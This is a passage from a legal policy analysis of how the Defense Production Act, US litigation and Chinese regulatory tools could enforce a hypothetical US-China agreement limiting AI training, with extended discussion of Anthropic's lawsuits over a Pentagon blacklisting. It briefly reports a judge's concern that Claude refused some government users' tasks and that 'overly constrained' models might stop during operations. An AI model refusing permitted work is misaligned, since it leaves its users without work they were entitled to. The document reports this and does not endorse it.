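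Some experts told the AP that using the DPA this way would be unprecedented. Rozenshtein thought the legality depended on exactly what the government demanded, and that the statute's ambiguities helped both sides. An order for faster delivery of the existing product would have been close to an ordinary priority order. An order to remove the contract's restrictions, or to retrain the model without its safeguards, would have been much harder to defend. BIS's rules let a supplier reject a rated order if the buyer will not meet the supplier's regular terms of sale, or if the order is for an item the supplier does not supply. Anthropic could have made both arguments. The Pentagon could have replied that the rules do not protect terms that limit military use.

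No court heard these arguments. By that Friday, the administration had apparently dropped the DPA threat and chosen the supply chain designation instead, according to Lawfare. In September, a federal appeals court upheld the resulting ban on military contracts, as Reuters reported in *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), but the ruling did not settle what the DPA allows.

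### Production and restriction

Critics of Biden's order argued that the DPA is about production, not restriction. That objection is weak against a reporting duty, which restricts nothing, but more serious against the ceiling clause.

Officials have used Title I to stop private activity before. In October 1950, the government banned new construction of bowling alleys, racetracks and other places of amusement to save materials for defense. Under BIS's current rules, an allocation order can make a company stop producing an item or stop using certain materials or facilities. Even an ordinary priority order restricts a company by forcing it to make other customers wait.

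In each of these cases, however, the government restricts one use of a resource to leave more of it for another. A builder who could not use steel for a racetrack left more steel for tanks. The ceiling clause would instead stop a training run because the result might be dangerous, even if nobody else needed the chips.

The government could answer that Title I does not mention this distinction. Title I lets the president allocate resources as he considers necessary "to promote the national defense", and preventing a cyberattack arguably does that. LawAI also cites guidance from the committee that coordinates these powers, which allows their use to protect against terrorism, cyberattacks and pandemics. But agencies can follow that guidance by securing generators or vaccines, and the guidance does not establish that they may ban a civilian product that might contribute to an attack.

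### Allocating chips to companies that respect the ceiling

LawAI describes a way to use Title I as a partial licensing system. The government would allocate scarce AI chips only to companies that met its safety requirements. For the example agreement, companies would have to promise to respect the ceiling.

Under a 2012 executive order that is still in force, the secretary of defense, energy or homeland security would first have to determine in writing that the program was necessary or appropriate for the national defense. The Commerce Department could then write the allocation rule, because the order gives it Title I powers over most industrial goods and services. Nvidia and other suppliers would deliver chips only to buyers that had made the promise. If a supplier canceled a delivery to comply, section 707 would protect it from a claim for breach of contract.

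Commerce could also extend the rule to chips that companies already own. Title I covers services and facilities as well as materials, so the department could try to allocate capacity in existing data centers and at cloud companies. An import condition under IEEPA could not do this. Title I's wording therefore gives the government a better argument for a domestic ceiling than either of the other two statutes does.

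Section 101(b) limits the use of Title I to control how a material is distributed in the civilian market. The president must first find that the material is scarce and essential to the national defense, and that defense needs cannot otherwise be met without seriously disrupting civilian supply.

AI chips may well be scarce, but the ceiling on training runs would not relieve the shortage. A company that promised to respect the ceiling could still buy 100,000 chips and use them for many runs just below 10^24 FLOP. If chip production later caught up with demand, the president could no longer find that chips were scarce, even though large training runs would have become easier. The findings required by section 101(b) concern materials, so the government might try to avoid them by regulating data centers as facilities. It would still have to explain how the ceiling helped supply anything the country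 needed.

LawAI also suggests that the government order noncompliant companies to prioritize other work. The Pentagon could place rated orders for so much computing that a developer had none left for its own training. At $2 an hour per chip, reserving 100,000 H100s for a year would cost about $1.75 billion. The orders would also have to serve a real defense purpose, and the developer could still train on chips rented elsewhere.

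LawAI calls this an unprecedentedly aggressive use of Title I. In April 2020, the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) used the allocations power to keep scarce masks and gloves in the United States by requiring its approval for exports. LawAI overlooks this case when it says that no government has used the power since the end of the Cold War. The Biden administration used priority orders during the pandemic but not allocations.

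LawAI suggests that officials may avoid the allocation power because they doubt its legal scope. They have also seldom needed it, because a priority order can usually secure supplies for one defense program without dividing up a whole market. Allocation requires officials to choose between civilian buyers and defend each choice to the companies that lose out.

FEMA's order supports the government's case because it restricted private sales under Title I. But the order kept masks available for American hospitals, which fits the Act's usual purpose. A developer would probably win a challenge to a chip allocation designed to enforce the ceiling, and the major questions doctrine would give the developer another argument.

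### Agreements to pause or pace training

Section 708 would let developers limit training together without a government order. Suppose Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each wanted to stop at a certain size but feared that the others would continue. A promise among them could solve that problem, but competitors that agree to limit what they produce normally risk prosecution and private lawsuits under antitrust law.

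If the president finds that conditions may pose a direct threat to the national defense, officials can invite the companies to negotiate an agreement. The sponsoring official must certify that the agreement is necessary, and the attorney general must find that no arrangement less harmful to competition would work. Companies that follow the approved terms then have a defense against federal and state antitrust claims and against claims that they broke contracts with others. An approval lasts five years, and officials can renew it.

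In August 2020, FEMA approved an agreement under section 708 of the Defense Production Act so that manufacturers and distributors could coordinate medical supplies. LawAI thinks AI companies could use the same section to share information about dangerous abilities, adopt common safety standards, or pause or pace increases in the size of training runs.

The production objection would also apply to an agreement to produce less, but more weakly, because Section 708 covers agreements that "help provide for the national defense" and no company would be acting against its will. A rival or customer would be more likely to sue than a participant, and could argue that the agreement protected the companies' profits more than the country. Officials would therefore need to record evidence of the danger.

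The agreement would bind only the companies that signed it. They could write penalties into it and try to enforce them against each other as a contract, but they might all decide to abandon it. A new developer could stay out of the agreement and train a larger model. Section 708 also provides no defense under European competition law, which could matter to companies that sell their models in Europe.

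### An act that keeps expiring

Most of the DPA expires on a date set by Congress. Congress has renewed it at least 53 times since 1950, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026), but the latest extensions have been short.

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| September 30, 2025 | Most of the Act expired |
| November 12, 2025 | A temporary spending law revived it until January 30, 2026 |
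| December 2025 | The annual defense law extended it to September 30, 2026 |
| September 2, 2026 | Another temporary spending law extended it to December 11, 2026 |

Section 2004 of a bill printed in the Congressional Record (2026) extends the Defense Production Act to December 11, 2026. The bill passed the Senate 90 to 6 and the House 370 to 48, according to *CR Funds Agencies at FY 2026 Levels Through Dec. 11* (Smith, 2026). The Act was therefore still in force on October 22, when Trump said he would use it to spend $150 million on raising gasoline and diesel production (CBS News, *Trump to use the Defense Production Act to boost U.S. gas*). Unless Congress acts again, most of the Act will expire on December 11.

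Four sections of the Act do not expire. Section 104 bars wage and price controls unless Congress approves them, section 707 protects companies that obey orders, section 708 covers voluntary agreements, and section 721 provides for government review of foreign investments. A voluntary agreement to pause training could therefore remain in force even if the government's power to allocate chips lapsed.

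Ramish and colleagues explained that during the 2025 lapse, agencies could not issue new rated contracts, but companies still had to carry out existing ones. The effect of a lapse on a reporting rule is less clear. The text of Section 705 allows the president to collect information for two years after the Act ends, but the section is not among the four permanent ones, so a company could plausibly argue that it may stop reporting.

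The main bill for a longer renewal is H.R. 7688, the DPA Modernization Act of 2026, which would extend the DPA to September 30, 2031. A House committee approved it 41 to 0 in April, but the Senate had no companion bill by mid-August. The House bill would raise the maximum fine for withholding information to $100,000, which is still tiny compared with the cost of a frontier training run.

The bill would also make an AI ceiling harder to impose. The president could use Title I only during a national emergency he had declared, a declared natural disaster or a public health emergency. A related amendment, which the House Rules Committee (2026) published in June, would limit control over the civilian distribution of any material to one year, with a single extension of up to 180 days. A chip allocation supporting the example agreement would then have to end within about 18 months.

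The dispute with Anthropic could make Congress more cautious about renewing the broad version. In *Warren, Kim Statement on Reports Secretary Hegseth May Use DPA*, two senior Democrats on the Senate committee that oversees the Act objected to using it against the company.

### Applying the Act to the four clauses

The reporting clause fits the DPA best. BIS could survey every organization that owns more than 16 H100s and ask about training runs above 10^22 FLOP. A single survey would be close to what BIS already does, but a permanent register would be more open to challenge. BIS might therefore repeat the survey every year and explain each time why it needs new answers.

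The reporting clause's low thresholds would add to the difficulty. Biden's order set thresholds 10,000 times higher for training runs and about 6,000 times higher for clusters. Section 705 applies to "any person", so BIS could question a university with 20 chips, but it would have to connect that university's work to the national defense. It might do so by arguing that it cannot measure the country's total computing capacity without counting small clusters.

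BIS could not freely pass companies' answers to China. If a company requests confidentiality, the Act protects its information unless the president determines that withholding it would harm the national defense. The United States could more easily share national totals, provided they did not reveal any single company's figures. If China wanted reports on individual training runs, negotiators would need the companies' consent or a presidential determination, which could be challenged in court.

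The DPA would support only part of the release clause. Under section 705, BIS could demand the results of safety tests that a developer had already run. The government might also place a rated order for early access to a new model, which would put its testers ahead of other customers. The developer could try to reject the order by arguing that it did not yet supply the model to anyone. Once the government had access, the priorities power would give it no grounds to stop the developer from serving others.

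The Act would add little to enforcement of the transfer clause. Officials could ask who holds a model's weights and how the developer protects them, as they did under Biden's order. That information could help BIS decide which transfers to license, but the license requirement would still have to come from export control law.

For the ceiling clause, a voluntary agreement under section 708 is much more likely to survive in court than a chip allocation. The president could promise China that he would seek such an agreement and report which companies had joined. He could also use Title III to buy equipment for monitoring large data centers, if he could make the determinations that title requires. Both governments could use the monitoring to detect that a company was breaking its promise, but the Act would not give American officials a reliable way to stop the company's training run.

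## Writing an order that survives a lawsuit

A developer that receives an order to stop a training run or withhold a model can challenge it in court within days. Anthropic sued in March 2026, five days after the Pentagon formally notified the company that it was a "supply chain risk". By the end of September, one court had struck down the Pentagon's measures and another had upheld a closely related one. Both judgments depended partly on what officials had written down and when, which a better-prepared government could control.

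### Who can sue and where

To sue in federal court, a plaintiff needs standing, meaning a real injury that the order causes and the court can remedy. A developer that must cancel a run or apply for a license would easily meet this test. A customer that loses access to a model, as Legion LegalTech did in June, can usually meet it too. Investors normally have to leave the case to the company, because courts treat a fall in its share value as the company's injury, but they could sue over an order that barred their own investments.

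A state can sue over its own losses, but generally not on behalf of its residents. If the reporting clause covered a public university with 20 H100s, the state could object to the cost of compliance.

People who want the limit enforced would have much less access to the courts, which rarely let outsiders force the government to act against someone else. If officials quietly stopped enforcing the example agreement, an AI safety group probably couldn't get a judge to intervene, and China would have to complain through diplomacy.

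Most suits would begin in a federal district court. A San Francisco developer could usually choose between its home district and Washington, where the agencies are, but some statutes remove that choice. The Pentagon designated Anthropic under two laws. Anthropic (2026) explained in one of its petitions that challenges under the first go directly to the federal appeals court in Washington and those under the second go to a district court, so the company had to fight two cases at once. A challenge to an import condition on chips might belong in the Court of International Trade, and most claims for more than $10,000 in compensation go to the Court of Federal Claims.

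### How fast a judge can suspend an order

A judge can issue a temporary restraining order within hours and later replace it with a preliminary injunction, which lasts until the final judgment. The judge considers whether the plaintiff is likely to win, whether it would suffer harm that money could not repair if the court did not step in, how the court's order would affect each side, and what the public interest requires.

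Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco blocked the Pentagon's measures 17 days after Anthropic sued. She put her injunction on hold for a week so the government could appeal, according to Bloomberg Government's *DOJ to Appeal Court Order Halting Trump's Ban on Anthropic AI* (2026).

The U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit took four weeks to deny Anthropic's emergency motion against the parallel designation, in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The Department of War is the administration's name for the Defense Department. The judges compared a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" with judicial control over how the military obtains AI during a conflict, as quoted in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

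Training runs are short compared with lawsuits. Even a run 100 times above the ceiling would take about 23 days on 100,000 H100s running at half speed. The final rulings in Anthropic's two cases came 171 and 200 days after it sued. The ruling on the first motion would therefore probably determine whether a particular run went ahead.

The developer would argue that it could not recover lost profits from the government, which is generally immune from such claims. The government would answer that nobody can recall model weights once they are public. That answer is persuasive for the transfer clause but weaker for the ceiling clause, because a judge could let the run finish and order the developer to keep the weights secure and unused until judgment. Officials who think training itself is dangerous should be ready to explain why this compromise would not work.

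In *Trump v. CASA* (2025), the Supreme Court held that federal courts generally cannot issue injunctions broader than the plaintiffs need. So if one developer won an injunction, the ceiling could still bind its competitors, and each would have a strong reason to sue before it fell behind. But the Court left open whether judges can cancel an unlawful rule for everyone under the Administrative Procedure Act (APA).

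### Cases that become moot

The government can also end a case by changing the rule. Defense Distributed, a Texas company, posted files for 3D-printed guns in 2012. The next year, the State Department warned the company that it might have broken export rules. The company sued, lost its request for a preliminary injunction, and settled in 2018. It later sued the department again.

By then, the government had issued rules moving control of most such files to the Commerce Department. Another court briefly blocked the transfer, but an appeals court let it take effect in 2021. In *Defense Distributed et al v. United States Department of State et al* (2023), Judge Robert Pitman of the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Texas dismissed the claims as moot because the State Department no longer regulated the files. Ten years after the warning, the company still had no final ruling on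 whether the original control violated its right to free speech.

A defendant cannot always avoid a ruling this way. In *FBI v. Fikre* (2024), the government had taken a man off the No Fly List, but the Supreme Court let his suit over the listing continue because the government had not shown that it would not repeat the conduct. Pitman did not apply that kind of exception because the government had planned the transfer before Defense Distributed added the State Department to the second suit.

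If BIS replaced an is-informed letter with a general rule, it could argue that a challenge to the letter was moot, and the developer could respond by adding the rule to its suit. If BIS instead withdrew the letter but reserved the right to send another, *Fikre* would help the developer argue that the case was not moot.

### Claims about power and reasoning

The developer would mainly argue that officials had exceeded the power Congress gave them. Since *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), judges decide for themselves what an unclear statute means and no longer have to accept an agency's reasonable reading. The government's best answer is to rely on text that explicitly leaves a choice to officials, such as the ECRA provision that lets them decide which exports need a license. No comparable text supports the ceiling clause.

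The choice of defendant also matters, because the APA lets companies challenge agencies but not the president. ECRA exempts most export controls from APA review, so a developer challenging one would usually have to show a clear violation of the statute or the Constitution. The Supreme Court remarked in 2025 that such claims rarely succeed. A developer training a model in Texas would have a better chance than most, since it could point out that it had exported nothing.

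Where the APA applies, a judge can also cancel an order that the statute allows if the agency acted arbitrarily, for example by ignoring an important part of the problem, relying on factors that Congress did not intend it to consider, or contradicting its own evidence. The developer would ask why officials drew the line at 10^24 FLOP and not 10^25, and whether they had considered testing models instead of banning training runs.

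The government could answer that any line is somewhat arbitrary and that both countries had accepted this one. A judge might accept that but would still want evidence connecting the number to a danger the statute covers. If the agreement were the only document in the file, the developer could argue that officials acted to keep a diplomatic promise rather than for a reason Congress had approved. ECRA reduces this risk because it lists international commitments among its purposes. The DPA does not list them, so an order under it would need a separate explanation based on national defense.

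### Free speech

In the 1990s, the government treated strong encryption software as a weapon for export purposes, and two academics challenged the controls under the First Amendment. Daniel Bernstein, then a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program he had written. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a federal appeals panel ruled that programmers use source code to express ideas, and that officials had too much freedom to delay or refuse a license. The court then withdrew the opinion to rehear the case before more judges. The government loosened its rules in January 2000, and the rehearing never took place.

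Peter Junger, a law professor, wanted to post encryption programs for a course on computers and the law. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. But the judges accepted that code also performs a function, and that national security could justify regulating it. They did not strike down the controls but sent the case back to a lower court to consider the new rules.

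A developer would cite both cases to argue that model weights are protected too, since researchers also exchange and study them. The government could reply that a programmer can read source code to learn what its author thinks, but nobody can read billions of numbers that way. Weights are closer to object code, and the *Bernstein* panel did not rule on object code. The developer's case would be strongest if the transfer clause stopped it from publishing weights openly, because open publication resembles what Bernstein wanted to do. It would be weaker if the clause blocked a private sale to one foreign customer.

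Training is further from speech. The developer could argue that a model's answers are speech and that limiting training restricts the means of producing them, as limiting printing presses would restrict newspapers. Courts have not settled whether a model's answers count as the developer's speech. Even if they do, a judge would probably ask only whether the ceiling served an important interest without restricting much more speech than necessary, because it would apply equally to a model trained on poetry and one trained on chemistry. The Supreme Court assumed that this standard applied when it upheld the TikTok law in January 2025, and it accepted the government's national security concerns.

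The government would probably defeat a free-speech challenge if a statute authorized the ceiling. The transfer clause should set short deadlines for license decisions and allow prompt appeals, because the lack of such protections hurt the government in *Bernstein*. The reporting clause should be safe if it requires developers to report facts, such as the size of a run. Requiring them to publish opinions about their own models' dangers would be riskier.

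### Due process

The Fifth Amendment requires a fair procedure before the government takes away a person's liberty or property. A rule that applies to a whole industry normally doesn't require an individual hearing, but an order against one company often does.

In *Ralls v. Committee on Foreign Investment* (2014), the appeals court in Washington considered a presidential order that made a Chinese-owned company give up wind farms near a Navy site in Oregon. The judges held that the government should have given the company access to the unclassified evidence and a chance to rebut it. The same court followed this approach on August 18, 2026, in a case about Hesai, a Chinese sensor maker that the Pentagon had labeled a "Chinese military company". The court left the label in place while the Pentagon corrected its procedure, so winning a due process claim does not always free a company from an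 order.

The government's best argument for acting without warning is urgency. Officials can freeze a suspected terrorist group's money without notice because the group might move it. A developer about to publish dangerous weights could pose a similar problem. The argument would be less convincing for a training run scheduled months ahead, or for an order negotiated with China for a year.

Due process also requires clear rules. If officials did not say whether two consecutive runs on one model count together toward the ceiling, a developer could argue that it had no fair warning of what was illegal.

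### Compensation for a taking

The Fifth Amendment also requires the government to pay when it takes private property for public use. A regulation can count as a taking if it restricts property too severely. Judges usually consider how much value the owner lost, what the owner could reasonably have expected when it invested, and what kind of action the government took.

Two precedents favor the government. In 1942, officials closed gold mines so that miners would move to more urgent war work, and the Supreme Court decided in *United States v. Central Eureka Mining* (1958) that the owners were not owed compensation. In the late 1970s, President Carter halted commercial reprocessing of spent nuclear fuel because he feared it would spread plutonium. The owners of a nearly finished plant in South Carolina sued, and a federal appeals court ruled in 1988 that this was not a taking. A developer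 under the ceiling would probably lose less than the plant's owners did, since it could still use its chips for smaller runs or to serve customers.

The reporting clause could give developers a better claim. The Supreme Court has held that trade secrets are property, and that it can be a taking if the government discloses them after promising confidentiality. If BIS promised to keep a developer's reports confidential and then gave them to Chinese officials, the developer might be able to claim compensation.

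A takings claim would seldom stop the order, because the usual remedy is money. The government could therefore enforce a lawful limit while a court decided what, if anything, it owed.

### How far judges defer on national security

Judges defer to the government most on predictions about danger. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court accepted the government's judgment that even teaching peaceful skills to terrorist groups could help them commit violence. In *Trump v. Hawaii* (2018), it upheld restrictions on entry from several countries despite the president's hostile remarks about Muslims, because it found a plausible security reason for them. But Congress had made the conduct in the first case a crime, and in the second it had given the president broad authority over entry. In the steel and tariff cases, judges found no such authority and struck down the orders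 despite the security and economic concerns behind them.

A signed agreement with China would help the government in some ways. Officials could argue that suspending the order would make the United States violate the agreement and give China a reason to do the same. A judge would probably give that argument weight when considering the public interest, especially if an American diplomat described the likely consequences under oath. The agreement could also help officials explain why they chose a particular threshold.

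An executive agreement on AI would give judges less reason to read a statute broadly than a Senate-approved treaty would, and even a treaty was not enough in *Bond v. United States* (2014). A woman had spread irritating chemicals on a rival's car, mailbox and doorknob, and prosecutors charged her under the law that implements the Chemical Weapons Convention. The law's wording seemed to cover her, but the Supreme Court refused to apply it to a local assault without clearer words from Congress.

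### *Anthropic v. Department of War*

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon tested several of these claims at once. On February 27, 2026, after the company refused to drop its contract limits on military use, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology. A little over an hour later, Hegseth posted that he was directing the Pentagon to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, and that military contractors could not do business with the company. The designation became formal on March 3, and Anthropic received notice the next day.

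Hegseth relied partly on a 2010 law that lets him exclude suppliers from sensitive military computer systems because of the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or secretly tamper with them. On August 27, Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*, 2026).

The government's evidence was mainly a four-page memo, dated one business day after Hegseth's post. Its author, Emil Michael, was also the official negotiating the contract with Anthropic. He warned that the company could disable or change Claude during a military operation. Anthropic presented undisputed evidence that it could not access or alter a model once the Pentagon had deployed it, and that the Pentagon tested each new version first. The government then argued instead that a future version might contain hidden changes.

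The government's other actions did not fit that fear. Before designating Anthropic a danger, Hegseth threatened to use the DPA to compel its services. The day after he signed the designation, Michael told the company by email that they were "very close" to a deal. The government later discussed working with Anthropic on Mythos.

Lin found that officials had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticizing them in public, and had violated due process by giving it no chance to respond beforehand. She also ruled that the designation violated the APA. The 2010 law targets covert sabotage, but Anthropic had openly insisted on contract terms. Hegseth had not seriously considered less intrusive measures, although the law required him to, and the wrong official had prepared the risk assessment. The government admitted that no statute supported his ban on contractors' other business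 with Anthropic.

The company lost one claim, that Trump had no power to order every agency to stop using its products. Lin held that it had not shown he had clearly exceeded his constitutional authority. She canceled the designation and approved an injunction, but left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier through normal procedures.

A month later, the appeals court in Washington ruled the opposite way on the second designation. The table compares Lin's reasoning with the majority's, as reported in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026).

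| Issue | Judge Lin, August 27 | Appeals court in Washington, September 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Law behind the designation | Military procurement law of 2010 | Supply chain security law of 2018 |
| Evidence of risk | No basis for expecting sabotage | "Ample support" for the Pentagon's conclusion |
| Free speech | Officials retaliated for public criticism | Officials responded to a refused contract term |
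| Due process | No notice or chance to answer beforehand | Prompt notice and a fair chance to contest |
| Result | Designation canceled | Designation upheld, 2 to 1 |

The two courts ruled differently partly because they reviewed different actions. Lin also reviewed the government-wide ban and the ban on contractors' private business, which went well beyond protecting military systems. The courts also interpreted the same dispute differently. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, emphasized that Claude had refused some tasks from government users, and Reuters quotes his concern that "overly constrained" models might shut down during operations. Judge Karen Henderson dissented. At the May hearing, she had said she saw no evidence of malice and called the designation "a spectacular overreach", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments*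 (2026).

Neither dispute is clearly over. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court in Washington to rehear its case, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse still listed the case as open in mid-November. The government had already appealed Lin's March injunction, though both sides agreed to pause that appeal until the Washington court ruled. Huamani (2026) reported in *Judge* that the government was expected to fight the August ruling too.

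Government lawyers would cite the Washington ruling to defend an AI limit, but that ruling concerned what the military buys. Judges give the government more freedom when it buys than when it regulates private business. An order that stopped a developer from training a model for its own customers would look more like the measures Lin described as an exercise of sovereign power.

### The risk of singling out one company

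An order that names one company is faster to write but easier to challenge in court. In Lin's court, the government argued that AI models are too large and opaque for the Pentagon to inspect like ordinary equipment. That is a reasonable concern, but it applies to every advanced model, and the government conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than others of its kind. The main remaining difference between Anthropic and other developers was that officials did not trust it, and much of their evidence was the company's public statements.

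The June export letter was open to the same challenge. Anthropic was already suing the Pentagon, so it could have argued that Commerce was restricting only Anthropic's models to punish it for the lawsuit. Commerce had published no standard to show otherwise.

For the example agreement, officials should define which abilities or amounts of computing bring a model under a clause, then apply that definition to every developer. They can still act against a company if it is the only one that meets the definition. They should also avoid announcing a decision before the evidence is ready. A company that sues can use a president's angry post against the government in court, even if the formal order is carefully worded.

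### How pending bills can count against a power

If Congress is considering a bill to grant a power, the developer could also argue that lawmakers do not believe the president already has it. The Supreme Court has accepted similar arguments when Congress repeatedly rejected a policy. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Court noted that Congress had declined several times to create a program like the one the EPA had built from an old clause.

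A pending bill is weaker evidence than a rejected one. Its sponsors may want to confirm an existing power or end doubts about it, and other members may ignore the bill because they think current law is sufficient. The Remote Access Security Act is more useful to a developer than most bills because the House passed it. A developer could make a similar but weaker argument from the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, two pending bills that would create new federal powers over AI.

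On October 16, 2026, Politico published confidential draft legislation that Anthropic had circulated in Congress. According to The Next Web's report that month, the draft would let officials block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Anthropic's draft would also override some state laws, though the company said it would rewrite that part.

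Such a law could support an emergency order under the release clause, but not a fixed ceiling, which would apply to every large run even when no one could prove an imminent danger. It could also weaken the president's position. If Congress required officials to go to court before blocking a model, a developer could argue that officials may no longer use export licensing to block it. A president who supported a new bill would therefore want it to state that it leaves existing powers in place.

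### A drafting checklist

The checklist below assumes that a statute covers the conduct. It would work for a BIS rule carrying out the transfer clause, for example, but could not make a ceiling on domestic training lawful.

| Part of the order | What officials should do | Claim it helps to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Findings | Name the section they rely on and make each finding in its own terms, such as how foreign persons could obtain the weights | Action beyond the statute |
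| General criteria | Cover every model with the stated features, and explain how to count computing across several runs | Retaliation, unclear rules |
| Record | Collect the evidence and compare narrower options before announcing a decision, with a risk assessment from someone outside the negotiations | Arbitrary action, false reasons |
| Notice | Give each named company the unclassified evidence in writing | Due process |
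| Hearing | Let the company answer before the order becomes permanent | Due process |
| Time limits | Make emergency orders expire, and set deadlines for license decisions and appeals | Free speech, due process |
| Severable parts | Put weights, remote access and reporting in separate sections, each able to operate alone | Loss of the whole order because one part fails |

Advance notice can defeat an order if the developer uses the warning to publish the model's weights. Officials could instead issue a 14-day temporary order, send the evidence with it, and hold the hearing before it expires. They would need to record why they could not wait, citing facts about that model and its planned release. If the hearing showed they were wrong, they could let the order lapse.

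Severability matters most for remote access, because the claim that using a model remotely counts as an export is untested. If BIS put that claim in the same sentence as the control on weights, a judge who rejected it might suspend both. If BIS put them in separate sections, it could lose the argument over access and still require a license to send a copy of the weights abroad.

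## How China makes its companies comply

Under the example agreement, China would have to impose the same four rules on its own developers, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and ByteDance. Chinese officials would have little reason to fear a lawsuit like Anthropic's, but they would still have to choose a legal instrument and an agency to run it, and get companies and local governments to follow it.

### How an agreement becomes Chinese law

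China's constitution gives the State Council, the country's cabinet, the power to conclude treaties. *中华人民共和国缔结条约程序法* (1990), the National People's Congress' treaty procedure law, determines who else must approve them. The Standing Committee in the table is the smaller body that acts for the Congress, China's legislature, between its yearly sessions.

| Who decides | Which agreements | Possible AI example |
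|---|---|---|
| Standing Committee | Political treaties; agreements on territory, extradition or judicial assistance; agreements that conflict with Chinese laws; any that the parties agree to ratify | A binding treaty containing all four clauses |
| State Council | Other agreements that need approval under its own rules or the parties' terms | Limits that fit within existing Chinese laws |
| A single ministry | Matters within its own powers, unless they are of major importance or affect other ministries | An exchange of testing methods |

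In practice, the State Council has often approved treaties itself. Cai's *Chinese Foreign Relations Law* notes that it did so for many tax and investment agreements that it should have treated as "important" and sent to the Standing Committee. Regulations in force since January 2023 list ten types of treaty that need ratification. According to Xinhua's *China rolls out regulations on concluding treaties* (2022), officials must also report any treaty involving vital national interests to the Communist Party's Central Committee before concluding it. An AI limit agreed with the United States would almost certainly need that report. Once the Party leadership had agreed, a vote in the Standing Committee would be a much smaller obstacle than a vote in the US Senate.

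Approval alone would not clearly bind a company. The National People's Congress' *The Law on Foreign Relations of the People's Republic of China* (2023) requires the state, rather than companies, to fulfill its agreements in good faith and take "due measures" to implement them. Zhao's *国际条约在中国法律体系中的地位* (2010), a study of the status of treaties in Chinese law, found that China applies some treaties directly and others only through domestic legislation. Zhao argued that treaties should rank above ordinary laws and below the constitution, but acknowledged that Chinese law had not settled the question.

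In December 2023, China's highest court instructed judges to follow a treaty where it differs from Chinese law, as China Justice Observer's *SPC Interprets International Treaties & Practices in Chinese Courts* (2024) explains. But the instruction, which the Supreme People's Court (2024) based partly on the Foreign Relations Law, covers only civil and commercial cases with a foreign element, such as disputes over international sales or air transport. A dispute over an official's order to stop a training run would be neither civil nor commercial. A Chinese developer, like an American one, would therefore have no clear duty until its government issued a domestic rule.

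Under the Foreign Relations Law, when the UN Security Council adopts binding sanctions, the Foreign Ministry publishes a notice, and every organization and individual in China must comply with the notice. This shortcut would not cover an agreement between Washington and Beijing.

For anything else, a ministry can usually write the rule. Under the Legislation Law, however, it may add to companies' duties only on the basis of a law or a regulation, decision or order of the State Council, China's cabinet (*Legislation Law of the People's Republic of China*, English text from China Daily, 2023). American agencies also need delegated power, but the State Council can often supply the missing authority itself. Truman needed an act of Congress to seize the steel mills, whereas a Chinese premier could probably have relied on a State Council decision in a similar situation.

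### Registration and ministry rules

China's main control on AI releases is a ministry rule of this kind. In July 2023, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, and six other agencies issued interim measures on generative AI, only three months after publishing a draft. The measures took effect that August. The agencies relied on existing laws on cybersecurity, data and personal information, so the legislature did not have to act.

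A company must register its model with the CAC and pass a security assessment before offering the public a service that could influence opinion. According to *Trump’s AI Order Won’t Stymie U.S. Competition with China* (Sheehan, 2026), the company asks its model thousands of questions on sensitive subjects, from "incitement to subvert state power" to age discrimination, and the model must answer at least 90% of them "correctly". The company must also screen its training data. The CAC reports that 346 services had registered by the end of March 2025.

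Officials have used the same method for later problems. In March 2025, the CAC and three other agencies issued rules requiring companies to label AI-generated text, images and sound, and gave them until September to comply. Sheehan reports that officials call their approach "small, fast, flexible". They write a narrow rule for each problem, reuse tools from earlier rules, and leave many details to technical standards that companies help to draft.

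The legislature has followed more slowly and in general terms. In October 2025, it amended the Cybersecurity Law, which had not mentioned AI. Since January 1, 2026, the law has committed the state to support AI research and computing infrastructure, and to strengthen risk monitoring and safety supervision. The amendment also raised the maximum fine for the most serious security failures to 10 million yuan, about $1.4 million. The amendment doesn't limit AI training or create a license for it, but a ministry writing such a rule could now cite a law that mentions AI safety.

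### Summonses, suspensions and unwritten instructions

Much enforcement happens without a new rule. Under the Cybersecurity Law, officials can summon the head of a company when they find a serious security risk. In March 2021, the CAC and the police ministry had local officials summon 11 companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, over voice-based social apps and deepfake tools that had not gone through security assessments. A summons carries no penalty in itself, but officials use it to tell the company what they want and to imply that harsher action may follow.

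Officials can also suspend a service. On July 2, 2021, two days after the ride-hailing company DiDi listed its shares in New York against the CAC's wishes, the CAC opened a cybersecurity review and stopped the company from registering new users. Two days later, it ordered app stores to remove DiDi's app. DiDi publicly accepted a fine of about 8 billion yuan ($1.2 billion) in July 2022 but could not register new users again until January 2023. The 2023 AI measures similarly let regulators suspend an AI service if its provider refuses to correct a violation.

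Some instructions have no published legal basis. In September 2025, the Financial Times reported that the CAC had told ByteDance, Alibaba and other companies to stop testing and ordering the RTX Pro 6000D, a chip that Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. The CAC published no order. *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle* (MacCarthy, 2026) describes a similar instruction from 2026, in which authorities told Chinese users to uninstall Anthropic's models, citing security flaws.

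The chip instruction is the nearest precedent for the ceiling clause because it affected what companies could train with, not just what they could offer the public. Beijing's purpose was different (it wanted companies to buy Chinese chips), but the instruction shows that large developers will give up useful computing power when a regulator asks privately.

### Export reviews, investment reviews and Party channels

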